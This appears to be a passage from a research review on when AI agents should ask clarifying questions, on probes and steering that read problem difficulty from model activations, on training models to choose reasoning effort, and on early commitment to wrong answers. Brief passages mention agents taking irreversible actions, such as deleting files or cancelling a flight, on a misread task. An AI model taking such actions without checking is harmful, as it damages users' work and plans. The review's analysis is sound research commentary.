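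Across five agents, the average success rate on simulated customer-service tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3% when a trained model asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model four to five times larger asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 23.0%. The 3.7-point gain from training is small, and it looks bigger than it is because the average gives the 50 airline tasks the same total weight as the 115 retail tasks. Weighting every task equally reduces the gain to about 2.6 points. Unclear instructions seem to have caused few of the agents' failures, since one agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague instructions and only 18% of the time when it had the user's full intentions.

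### Asking or stating an assumption

OpenAI gives guidance on when an assistant should ask clarifying questions in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a formal framework for model behavior. The version of 27 October 2025 warns that an assistant might misunderstand a task, for example by deleting every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop (OpenAI, 2025). To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". An earlier version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Both versions leave the model to judge when a question is appropriate.

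Proceeding on a stated assumption often takes less time than asking. Suppose the agent drafts the email to finance and notes that it took "the team" to mean finance. If the note takes a minute to read and a wrong draft takes 10 minutes to fix, then with a 20% chance of a wrong draft the expected time is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes, less than the 5 minutes for a question. The agent can also keep working if the user is away.

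This approach works only if the user reads the note while the mistake is still easy to fix. Once the agent has sent the email, deleted the files or opened the credentials, the note only explains what went wrong. Before actions like these, asking the user is worth the interruption unless the agent can find the answer itself. The agents that cancelled the flight, for example, could have first checked for a suitable replacement without interrupting the user.

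A sensible policy would be for an agent to state its assumptions when the work is easy to undo, and to check or ask first when it isn't. None of the three benchmarks measures how well this would work. Liu and colleagues fail an agent that takes a critical action it should have withheld, even if it expresses doubt. The other two score the work against the original instructions, so an agent gets no credit for a note that would have let the user correct the mistake.

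Both approaches also require the agent to recognize that it is making an assumption. Agents rarely asked for clarification when constraints were unclear, so Huang and colleagues advise users to begin their instructions by stating what the agent may do and which data it may access.

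## Tests of whether models detect difficulty and novelty

An agent will ask a question or state an assumption only if it has some sign that its task isn't routine. Researchers have looked for such signs in a model's internal activity while it reads a question, its reply when asked how hard the question is, and the amount of reasoning it writes. Most of this work is about difficulty, and much less is about novelty. Novelty matters at least as much for misread tasks, because many of them are easy. The altered cowboy riddle, for example, is simpler than the original.

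### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read some property from these numbers. To build one for difficulty, researchers give the model a few hundred problems whose difficulty they already know. They record the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model has written anything, and fit a weight for each number:

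$$\hat{y}=b+\sum_j w_j h_j$$

Here *h* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights, *b* for a constant and *ŷ* for the predicted difficulty. The researchers choose the weights that give the smallest squared error on these problems, then test the probe on new problems. If the probe predicts their difficulty well, the activations contain information about difficulty that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use this information when it answers.

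Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 open-weight models. They sampled 500 problems from each set of mathematics questions, fitted each probe on 400 and tested it on the other 100, and rotated the groups until every problem had been tested once. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order of difficulty and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

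| Problems | Source of the difficulty labels | Range of correlations across models |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (American school mathematics contests) | People's results | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | People's results | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Language models' results | 0.37 to 0.58 |

(Each model's figure is for its best probe out of many, since the researchers tried every layer and several token positions. This probably inflates the scores slightly.)

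Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how difficult people find a problem much better than how difficult language models find it. But the two kinds of difficulty label cover different problems, which could explain the gap. The model-based labels are for GSM8K, a set of elementary word problems that may differ too little in difficulty for any probe to rank them well. Labeling one set of problems both ways would show whether the gap comes from the labels or the problems.

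A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model can tell whether it will fail. On the AMC problems, a coding model with half a billion parameters reached 0.84, while a model from the same family 64 times its size reached 0.83. The two must differ greatly in which problems they can solve, yet probes on their activations ranked the problems about equally well. The probes may be detecting topic, notation or length, which all help predict whether people will struggle.

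Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, tried to predict a model's own failures. They had each model answer every question three times, and called a question easy for that model if all three answers were right and hard otherwise. They then trained a small neural network to predict from the model's hidden states how good its final answer would be. At test time the network sees only the hidden state at the end of the question. These are the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts text and images:

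| Test | Asking the model how hard the question is | Agreement among repeated answers | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (questions about images) | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| StrategyQA (questions with implicit steps) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

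When asked directly, the model rated nearly every question easy. On GSM8K, it rated as hard only 0.5% of the questions that were hard for it. But its hidden state separated easy questions from hard ones well on most tests. GSM8K was the exception, perhaps because errors in multi-step arithmetic often arise during the working and can't be predicted from the question.

The title's claim that the model "already knows" goes further than this. The network learned from many examples of the model's successes and failures, a record the model did not have when asked. A person who had studied the same record might also have predicted the failures well. If the hidden state contained a general signal of coming failure, a network trained on one kind of question should work on another. A network trained on ScienceQA scored 0.89 on MMBench, close to the 0.94 of one trained on MMBench itself. But a network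 trained on StrategyQA scored only 0.66 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.81 for one trained on CommonsenseQA. So the network learns, at least in part, which kinds of question this model tends to get wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a network trained on a Qwen model did no better than chance on a Llama model. This is weaker evidence, because two models can represent the same information with different numbers.

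A probe of this kind cannot identify which requests will fail if the deciding fact is missing from the prompt. The request to rename `region` has the same wording whether or not an invoicing program uses the column, so the model's activations after reading it are also the same. At best, a probe would predict the true success rate of 69% for every such request, instead of the agent's estimate of 98%.

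### Making a problem seem easier or harder

If a model uses its internal signal of difficulty, changing that signal should change how it answers. Lugoloobi and Russell tested this by steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on MATH500. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, and they used the weights of their AMC probe as the direction.

Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty. Steering towards "hard" lowered it on medium and hard problems, except that one mild setting raised it on the hard ones. One would expect the opposite if treating a problem as easy made a model careless.

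One of their examples suggests that steering towards "easy" helps by getting the model to finish its answer, which can make a large difference for a model that often fails to finish. The problem asks how many positive numbers are in a list if they add up to 96, their squares add up to 144 and their cubes add up to 216. Without steering, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached its length limit. With steering, it worked through the problem using some Python code and gave the right answer, 64. In general, the steered answers were shorter and contained more code, so the steering direction seems to affect the style of the answer as well as any judgment of difficulty.

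In that example, steering also didn't make the model skip the work, which is the usual danger when a system mistakes a hard task for an easy one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that stop checking because a job looks simple. It also used only one small model, and Lugoloobi and Russell caution that the effect may be specific to it.

They tracked the same model through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving problems correctly. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The AMC probes stayed about as accurate or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. After they removed the general trend over training, versions of the model with better AMC probes still tended to score higher. This correlation comes from a single training run, so it doesn't establish that representing difficulty more clearly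 caused the better scores.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads (components that gather information from earlier tokens) that carry a model's signal of problem difficulty. They trained a probe on mathematics problems labelled by difficulty, then switched off all but one head in the last layer and measured how much that head raised the probe's reading on hard problems relative to easy ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, four heads responded mainly to easy problems and four to hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear pattern.

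When Lee and colleagues weakened Qwen's "easy" attention heads and strengthened its "hard" ones, the probe's difficulty reading for level-3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The reverse change lowered it to 1.6. The method nearly guaranteed these results, because they had picked the heads for their effect on the same probe.

A stricter test used a newly trained probe and measured the effect on different problems from those used to choose the heads. In Qwen, the change meant to make problems seem easier lowered the new probe's reading by 0.14, but the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.37. The change meant to make problems seem harder also lowered the reading slightly instead of raising it. The results were better for a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, where the reading moved in the intended direction for both changes. Even there, control heads of similar strength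 raised the reading more than the "hard" heads did. Lee and colleagues describe the controls' effects as weaker or opposite, which fits only some of these figures.

The effect on answer length is just as unsettled. In the first experiment, Qwen wrote 3% to 15% less when the researchers made fairly easy problems seem harder, and they suggest that the model gives up early on problems that look difficult. In the stricter test, Qwen instead wrote 108 fewer tokens on average when problems were supposed to seem easier. Making problems seem harder lengthened Llama's answers by 267 tokens. Researchers can therefore estimate difficulty fairly well from a model's activations, but there is little good evidence that models use the same signal to adjust how they work.

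### What models say about difficulty

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of 4,183 exam questions. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. Each question had a difficulty level based on real students' results. In a separate run, the models answered the questions themselves.

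The models' ratings agreed only weakly with the students' results, with an average rank correlation of 0.28. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation at 0.44, and GPT-5 had 0.34. The ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at rating, and the models' ratings tended to agree more with each other than with the students' results.

Li and colleagues then checked whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they themselves got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, little better than guessing, a failure the researchers call "metacognitive blindness". GPT-5 scored highest at 0.67, but The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand where human learners struggle* reported that even GPT-5 can't reliably predict which tasks it will fail.

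But the models were asked to rate how hard each question would be for students, not to predict that, and they could see the correct answer while rating. A model could rate every question perfectly and still score close to 0.5, because the questions that are hard for students are mostly not the ones that are hard for models. Over 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. The correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for the models as a group was only 0.13 on the medical exam and at most 0.39 elsewhere.

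Given this, GPT-5's scores of 0.73 on the Cambridge test and 0.72 on SAT reading are better than they look. GPT-5 got about 33 questions wrong on each, and chance alone would typically move the score about 0.05 from 0.5, so its ratings contained some information about its own errors on these tests. It scored 0.60 on the other two exams.

To learn whether a model can predict its own failures, researchers have to ask it for its chance of success before it sees the answer. Barkan and colleagues did this with coding tasks, and most of the models they tested ranked the tasks better than chance. Zhu and colleagues asked Qwen about difficulty without showing it the answer, but it called almost everything easy, so its replies were useless. Results therefore depend a good deal on the model and the wording of the question.

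Li and colleagues also told models to answer as a weak student would. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, so the models kept solving questions that a weak student would miss. Averaging the difficulty ratings a model gave in several such roles improved them, raising GPT-5's correlation with the students' results from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute the gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful role play.

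### Familiar names and unfamiliar tasks

The best-known evidence of an internal signal for familiarity concerns names. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. It identifies a group of features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts) that is active by default and steers the model toward declining to answer. When the question names someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default group and the model answers. When the name is unknown, the default group stays active and the model declines.

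The researchers then switched on the "known" features while asking about Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognize. The model replied that he plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without this intervention if a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model doesn't know the fact in question.

As in task misclassification, a sense of familiarity here takes the place of a more specific check. Recognizing a name is fair evidence that the model knows something about the person, but not that it knows the particular fact. Likewise, recognizing the opening of the cowboy riddle is fair evidence that the usual answer applies, but it doesn't show that the last line is unchanged.

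The parallel ends there, because the experiment concerns people and facts, not kinds of task. There is little evidence that models have a similar signal for unfamiliar *tasks*. Zhu and colleagues tested their network on new sets of questions, and Lee and colleagues tested their probe on GSM8K after training it on much harder problems. These experiments show how well a probe works on questions that are new to the probe, but not whether the model detects that a question is unlike what it has seen before.

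Minimal pairs would give a more direct test. Researchers could record a model's activations on the original and altered versions of many riddles, train a probe to tell the two apart, and try it on new pairs. If the probe succeeded on riddles that the model got wrong, the model would have detected the change but not used it in its answer. If the probe failed, the model might not have detected the change at all. The remedy would be to improve how the model uses information it already has in the first case, and how carefully it reads the riddle in the second.

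The behavioral evidence is mixed. Jang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B usually picked up a puzzle's altered conditions early but lost them later, which suggests that it had detected the change. An agent that asks no questions when a constraint is missing gives no sign of having detected the omission.

A good difficulty detector wouldn't fill this gap. Someone who mistakes an altered riddle for the original can correctly judge it easy and still answer it wrong. The column-renaming job looks easy because the agent has misread it, so a low reading on a difficulty probe is to be expected. To catch such errors, a system needs some sign that the task differs from the usual one, regardless of how hard either is.

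### Choosing how much to reason in advance

The third possible sign of detection is effort. If a model recognizes which problems are hard, it could reason at length about those and answer the rest quickly. Zhu and colleagues used their hidden-state estimates to set the amount of effort, taking a single answer when a question seemed easy and combining up to ten when it seemed hard. On three tests, this was more accurate than the other ways of estimating difficulty and used fewer or about as many tokens. Letting the model judge difficulty itself saved tokens but lowered accuracy, because the model called most questions easy.

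A model can also save effort by stopping early, with a monitoring method deciding after each step whether it has reasoned enough. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, explain why choosing a mode before any reasoning is harder. A method that stops early can use the reasoning so far as well as the question, for instance by checking whether the model has reached the same answer three times in a row, while a method that chooses in advance has only the question. In their experiments, a stock sentence saying that the model had finished thinking replaced its reasoning at this stage. Because the sentence was the same for every question, it carried no information about any of them.

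Tan and colleagues adapted early-stopping methods to this harder choice and tested them on three reasoning models. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The figures in brackets are the accuracy expected from skipping the same share of problems at random.

| Method | MATH500: reasoning skipped | MATH500: accuracy | GPQA: reasoning skipped | GPQA: accuracy |
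|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 0% | 93.0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Never reason | 100% | 78.0% | 100% | 19.2% |
| Ask the model for its confidence | 77% | 82.6% (81.5%) | 55% | 29.3% (32.1%) |
| Ask the model whether it needs to reason | 27% | 90.0% (89.0%) | 21% | 38.9% (41.6%) |
| Probe on the hidden state | 8% | 92.2% (91.7%) | 7% | 47.0% (45.6%) |
| Probability of a trial answer | 8% | 93.2% (91.7%) | 4% | 47.0% (46.4%) |

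Tan and colleagues conclude that internal signals (the last two rows) are generally better guides than asking the model. Methods that use these signals do keep accuracy higher, but mainly because they rarely skip the reasoning. They beat random skipping by 0.5 to 1.5 points, while asking the model gains about a point over random skipping on MATH500 and loses almost three on GPQA. The researchers also chose the thresholds for the internal methods by hand after seeing which worked best, so even the small gains may be overstated.

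Some of the paper's larger gains rest on very few problems. Several methods improved the smallest model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME by 6.7 points, which is one problem in fifteen. Tan and colleagues stress that no method was best throughout and the ranking changed with the model and the test.

The instruction to skip reasoning had little effect on the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. On the AIME, it wrote an average of 13,933 tokens when told that it had finished thinking and 11,155 when left to reason normally. Tan and colleagues suspect that it started reasoning again in its answer. Someone who looked only at the chosen mode would conclude that the model had treated the problems as easy, even though it wrote more than it did when reasoning normally.

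### Training a model to choose

Developers can train the model itself to choose how much to reason instead of adding a monitor. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each response with one of three words: NoThink for a quick answer, Short for brief reasoning or Long for extended reasoning. They used a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answered each problem eight times, and training made the answers that earned more than the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely.

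The main difficulty is that training tends to collapse into a single mode. If one mode has a small advantage, the model picks it more often, so that mode receives more of the rewards and becomes even more likely. The other modes soon become too rare to recover. If a mode's probability falls to 1%, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight answers. The other 92% have no answers in that mode to compare, so training on them can't reinforce it even when it would have been better for that problem.

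Kassenaar and colleagues ran into this in their first attempt. They used Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, and a model with two modes, Short and Long. In every version of the experiment, the model collapsed into a single mode within 30 to 50 training steps, and which mode it was depended only on the reward settings.

One reason was that longer reasoning didn't help on this task. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and reasoning for longer didn't let the model solve problems it had failed to solve briefly. A model can't learn to match its effort to the problem if extra effort never helps. The other reason was that the labels stopped affecting how much the model wrote, which was about 1,000 tokens whether it chose Short or Long. If both labels lead to the same behavior, the model does best by always choosing the one with the higher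 reward.

For the second attempt, they moved to competition mathematics, where problems vary more, and made two main changes. They capped the brief modes, so that a NoThink answer beyond 1,024 tokens or a Short answer beyond 3,000 counted as wrong. This forced the labels to mean something and gave the model a reason to choose Long for problems that needed it. They also adjusted the learning signal to favor rarely used modes:

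$$A_i=r_i-\bar{r}+\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{3}-f\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for one answer, *r̄* is the group's average, *f* is the share of answers that used the same mode, and *β* sets the strength of the adjustment. A wrong answer gets a penalty if its mode makes up more than a third of the answers, and a right answer gets a bonus if its mode makes up less, so the adjustment never rewards an error. The researchers reduced *β* to zero later in training to check that the model would keep using the modes without the adjustment.

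The rewards for correct answers also depended on length. A correct answer of 256 tokens earned 1.25 in NoThink, 1.18 in Short and 1.00 in Long. At 800 tokens, NoThink and Short earned the same reward, and at 3,000 tokens, the reward for Short had dropped to that for Long.

With these changes, all three modes remained in use in each of three training runs, accounting for about 20%, 32% and 47% of answers. The model used NoThink mostly on the easiest of the five levels in MATH500 and Long mostly on the hardest, although it had no access to the level labels. The brief modes were more accurate than Long, as one would expect if they received the easier problems. On MATH500, the average response length fell 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

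Only part of that 41% saving comes from matching the mode to the problem. The researchers also trained versions of the model with one fixed mode, and their responses became shorter too. By their estimate, a fixed mode would need about 3,570 tokens to reach the same accuracy, 27% more than the three-mode model. So of the roughly 2,000 tokens saved per problem, about 1,200 would have come from training a fixed mode and about 760 from matching the mode to the problem. Without further training, the three-mode model also used 76% fewer tokens on GSM8K, where most problems are easy, and 12% fewer on the AIME, where most are hard.

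Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, make the reward for brevity depend on how easy each problem is. A reference model attempts every training problem several times, and they record its success rate and the average length of its answers. During training, a correct answer without reasoning earns a full bonus. A correct answer with reasoning earns only a fraction of it:

$$\lambda=\exp\left(-\alpha\,\frac{T}{\tau}\right)$$

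*T* is the length of the answer, *τ* is the reference model's average length on that problem, and *α* is 0.9 times its success rate. An answer of average length keeps exp(−0.9), or 41%, of the bonus on a problem that the reference model always solves, and exp(−0.09), or 91%, on one that it solves one time in ten. Long reasoning therefore reduces the bonus more on easy problems.

In these results, good selection is hard to separate from good training in general. The table counts a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was right. DeepScaleR, the comparison in the middle row, was trained on the same problems without special control of effort.

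| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | School word problems: solved | Tokens | AIME 2024: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |

When2Think scored ten points higher on the AIME than the starting model and used 28% fewer tokens, but DeepScaleR did about as well with even fewer. The case for selection is stronger on the school problems, where When2Think matched DeepScaleR's accuracy with 23% fewer tokens. Its answers to these problems were longer than the starting model's, so training did not simply cut effort on easy problems. The starting model may have been reasoning too little about some of them. A version of When2Think that always reasons scored 1.1 points higher on the school problems but used 57% more tokens.

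Both methods teach a model how much reasoning is usually needed for problems that look a certain way. This works for mathematics contests, where hard problems tend to look hard, but it could make misreading worse for requests that look routine and occasionally aren't. Suppose a quick answer is right for every routine request and wrong for every exception, while longer reasoning is right for both, and nothing in the wording distinguishes them. Under Kassenaar and colleagues' rewards for 256-token answers, a correct answer receives 1.18 in Short mode and 1.00 in Long mode. If 5% of the requests are exceptions, quick answers average 0.95 × 1.18, or about 1.12, compared with 1.00 for longer reasoning. Training would therefore teach the model to answer every request quickly unless more than about 15% were exceptions.

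## Experiments that trace a wrong start through later reasoning

A wrong start would do little harm if models usually corrected it later. Researchers test whether they do by interrupting a model partway through its reasoning and forcing it to answer. They keep the text the model has written so far, add the marker that ends its reasoning, append a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the answer and its probability. Repeating this at many points shows when the answer stops changing. An inherent weakness of the method is that the added phrase makes the model answer when it might otherwise have kept reasoning.

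### Wrong first steps

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, ran two small reasoning models 64 times on each of 60 AIME problems. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach, and made the model answer at the end of that step. They excluded problems that a model always or never solved. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's final accuracy was 40% lower on average when its answer after the first step was wrong than when that answer was right.

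This doesn't show that the first step caused the failures. A hard problem makes both the early and final answers more likely to be wrong, and the researchers controlled for difficulty only by sorting problems into three broad groups. They also counted a merely unfinished first step as wrong if the model couldn't yet answer from it.

The second experiment is better evidence that a wrong start causes later errors. The researchers took a model's correct final write-up, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and presented the rest to the model as its own first step. In another version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10 and left the working intact. The DeepSeek model solved 94.8% of problems after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. This fits the idea that a model treats its own earlier words as evidence.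 The altered step also prompted little extra checking, since the DeepSeek model wrote only 18% more tokens after it and Qwen3-8B only 2% more. These averages include runs that never recovered, so they don't measure how many extra tokens a successful recovery takes.

Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark called LaBoR, which pairs 53 competition problems with wrong first steps. Seven of the eight models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower when given the wrong step than when starting fresh, a difference of roughly two to six problems. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest score at 47.2%, did not score lower. The models used more tokens when they started from the wrong step.

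These losses are surprisingly small, given that the researchers kept only first steps from which two DeepSeek models had failed to recover. One reason is that the models fail most of these problems anyway, which leaves little room for a drop. The type of text may also matter, since the first steps in LaBoR are exploratory reasoning, averaging 1,355 tokens, and a model may abandon an exploration more readily than a finished solution containing a wrong number.

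Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, found a similar problem in grid puzzles. They define premature commitment as adopting a provably wrong configuration and keeping it for at least three steps. A language model judge found it in 32% of 455 failed runs by DeepSeek V3.2. To test whether it causes failures, the researchers replaced a correct opening with a wrong one. Accuracy fell by 20.8 points on Bridges, a puzzle about connecting islands, and by 11.3 on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors. (The paper's introduction gives about 11 points for both.)

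An error can be common in failed runs without causing them. Repeated reasoning, for example, appeared in 33% of failed runs, but adding it in the experiment did no measurable harm. Premature commitment did cause failures, though DeepSeek often recovered from it. The model normally solves 74% of the Bridges puzzles and did comparably well with a correct opening, so it must still have solved about half after a wrong opening. None of eleven prompts, including instructions to plan and examples of recovering from mistakes, significantly improved its results on hard Bridges puzzles.

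### The commitment point

The commitment point is the step in a model's reasoning after which its answer no longer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for it by forcing an answer after every sentence. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence *i*, they place the commitment point at the sentence with the largest rise:

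$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS-20B's runs on MATH500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence stayed high afterwards. This suggests that the model commits suddenly, which the formula alone can't show because every run has a largest rise. Gemma 4 often reached its largest rise after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Much of the text that followed sounded like doubt or checking but barely changed the probability of the answer.

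The researchers then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME problems and forced a new answer. These are the shares of runs in which the original answer survived:

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the commitment point | Changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the model still had its intact earlier reasoning when the changes came after the commitment point. For changes before that point, the researchers had removed everything after it, so the model had only the corrupted text. Changing half the numbers in the later text still altered the answer in 28% of runs, so later reasoning can affect the answer, though it rarely changes it when left unaltered.

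These results provide little evidence about how models get stuck on wrong answers, because Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which reasoning improved the output and dropped those in which the model was right without reasoning. They therefore mostly measured how a model arrives at a better answer. In many of the runs, the model first favored a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned it.

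GPT-OSS-20B tended to reach the same interim answers when it attempted a problem more than once. Of all the interim answers in two attempts at a problem, typically 71% appeared in both. One would expect this overlap if a problem tended to lead the model to a particular misreading. But some of the shared answers could be intermediate results, such as a sum that the model still had to double.

### The car-wash question and the STAR prompt

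In July 2026, Jo published *Committed Before Reasoning*, a study of the car-wash question in Qwen3-8B. The model answered the question 210 times under five system prompts, half the time with extended reasoning on. It first recommended walking in 194 runs and driving in 10, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6.

Extended reasoning helped only slightly. The model chose walking in 100 of 105 runs without it and 94 of 105 with it, which the study reports as a gain of about 5 percentage points. Nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning on, a split that would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

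The much larger benefit seen in an earlier version of the experiment mostly disappeared when Jo raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Under the lower limit, the rate of wrong commitments fell as low as 45% for one of the prompts, but the limit had cut the model off mid-reasoning in 31 of the 35 runs with no recommendation.

The more puzzling result concerns STAR, the prompt that makes a model write down the situation, task, action and result. It had largely cured the error in Jo's February experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it didn't help Qwen3-8B at all:

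| System prompt | Sonnet 4.5: recommended driving | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off: chose walking | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on: chose walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| Role of an expert advisor | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Role and STAR | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Role and user profile | 30% | 100% | 85% |
| All of these combined | 100% | 100% | 85% |

(Each figure comes from 20 runs. The combined prompt for Sonnet also included background about the user's situation.)

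The July study reused the February prompts verbatim, so a difference in wording can't explain the conflict, but the scoring changed. In February, Jo counted the phrases recommending each option across the whole response, whereas the July study used only the first recommendation. A response that began with "walk" and ended with "drive" would fail in July but could have passed in February. The scoring change is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since Sonnet's correct STAR responses had already put the car in the task line.

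The most likely cause is therefore the model. Qwen3-8B is small, and it did so badly with every prompt that STAR could not have made it much worse. It chose walking in 40 of 40 sampled runs with STAR and 34 of 40 with no system prompt. With reasoning off, it also chose walking every time with two other prompts. The data are clear evidence that STAR failed to help Qwen3-8B, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

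According to *Committed Before Reasoning*, a format with an early slot for the action may lock in the wrong answer. However, Sonnet filled in the same slot, and with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B had already reasoned at length before it reached the form. A simpler explanation for the conflict is that STAR makes a model write down its reading of the task, which helps only if that reading is right. This is plausible but unconfirmed. One could test it by writing in Qwen3-8B's task line that the car has to get to the car wash, and seeing whether the model then recommends driving.

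The July study also looked inside the model for signs that it had committed to an answer. It used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. From activations just before Qwen3-8B made its recommendation, the oracle read "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that chose walking and in 5 of 6 that chose driving, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. The model may therefore have leaned towards walking at first even in runs where it correctly chose driving.

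This evidence is preliminary. Recipes and arithmetic are weak controls because the oracle could be detecting a question about a short distance rather than a decision to walk. A question about the same distance that the model answers with "drive" would be a better control. The oracle was also very sensitive to how its question was worded. On text that already contained the recommendation to walk, it succeeded in 2 of 16 cases with one question and 11 of 16 with another.

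### Reasoning that replaces a right answer

Sometimes the start is right and the reasoning goes wrong later. In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied image-based multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly. They measured the probability of each option before the reasoning and after each quarter of it. Before any reasoning, the correct option had a slightly higher average probability than the eventual wrong answer (0.285 versus 0.268). After the first quarter, the wrong answer had the higher average (0.285 versus 0.266), and this remained true until the end.

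The wrong answer had taken a permanent lead by the midpoint in 33.8% of the errors, so about two-thirds settled later. The reversal in the averages is also less striking than it sounds, because the differences are tiny. And the researchers selected runs that ended in error, so the wrong answer had to overtake the correct one at some point.

Their tests also suggest that the model still had useful evidence from the image when it answered. At the end of the reasoning, showing the real image instead of a blank, blurred or unrelated one raised the probability of the correct option by 0.074 and of the wrong option by only 0.015. Pan and colleagues then shifted some of the model's attention from its own text to relevant parts of the image, without changing the reasoning. This corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of its right answers wrong. Most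 errors remained, but some occurred because the model gave its written reasoning more weight than the image.

### Recovery from a wrong start

A model that reaches the right answer after a wrong start may not have detected the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that alters one step of a correct solution and makes the model continue from there. The model may fix the error, carry it through to a wrong answer, or bypass it without mentioning it and still answer correctly. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts false sums, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and checks the later reasoning and the final answer separately.

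*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four open-weight models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was, but that inserting expressions of uncertainty steered them away from wrong paths. The paper attributes the failures mainly to poor monitoring, or not detecting errors during reasoning. The low success rate suggests that the models also had trouble correcting errors that had been pointed out.

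A model may be less likely to correct a wrong answer when it has supported that answer with a structured argument. When Jo challenged Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers, the model corrected nearly all of those it had given without STAR. It corrected two of the three it had given with STAR, and failed to correct the only one it had given with STAR and a user profile. Jo suggests that the model found it harder to contradict an argument it had laid out in steps, but the STAR results cover only four wrong answers, all from runs that had failed despite the prompt.

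### When early commitment saves effort

Committing early to a right answer is efficient. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect when a model commits to an answer and stopped its reasoning there. On MATH500, one setting cut GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of its accuracy, while a more cautious setting cut them by 26% and kept 98%.

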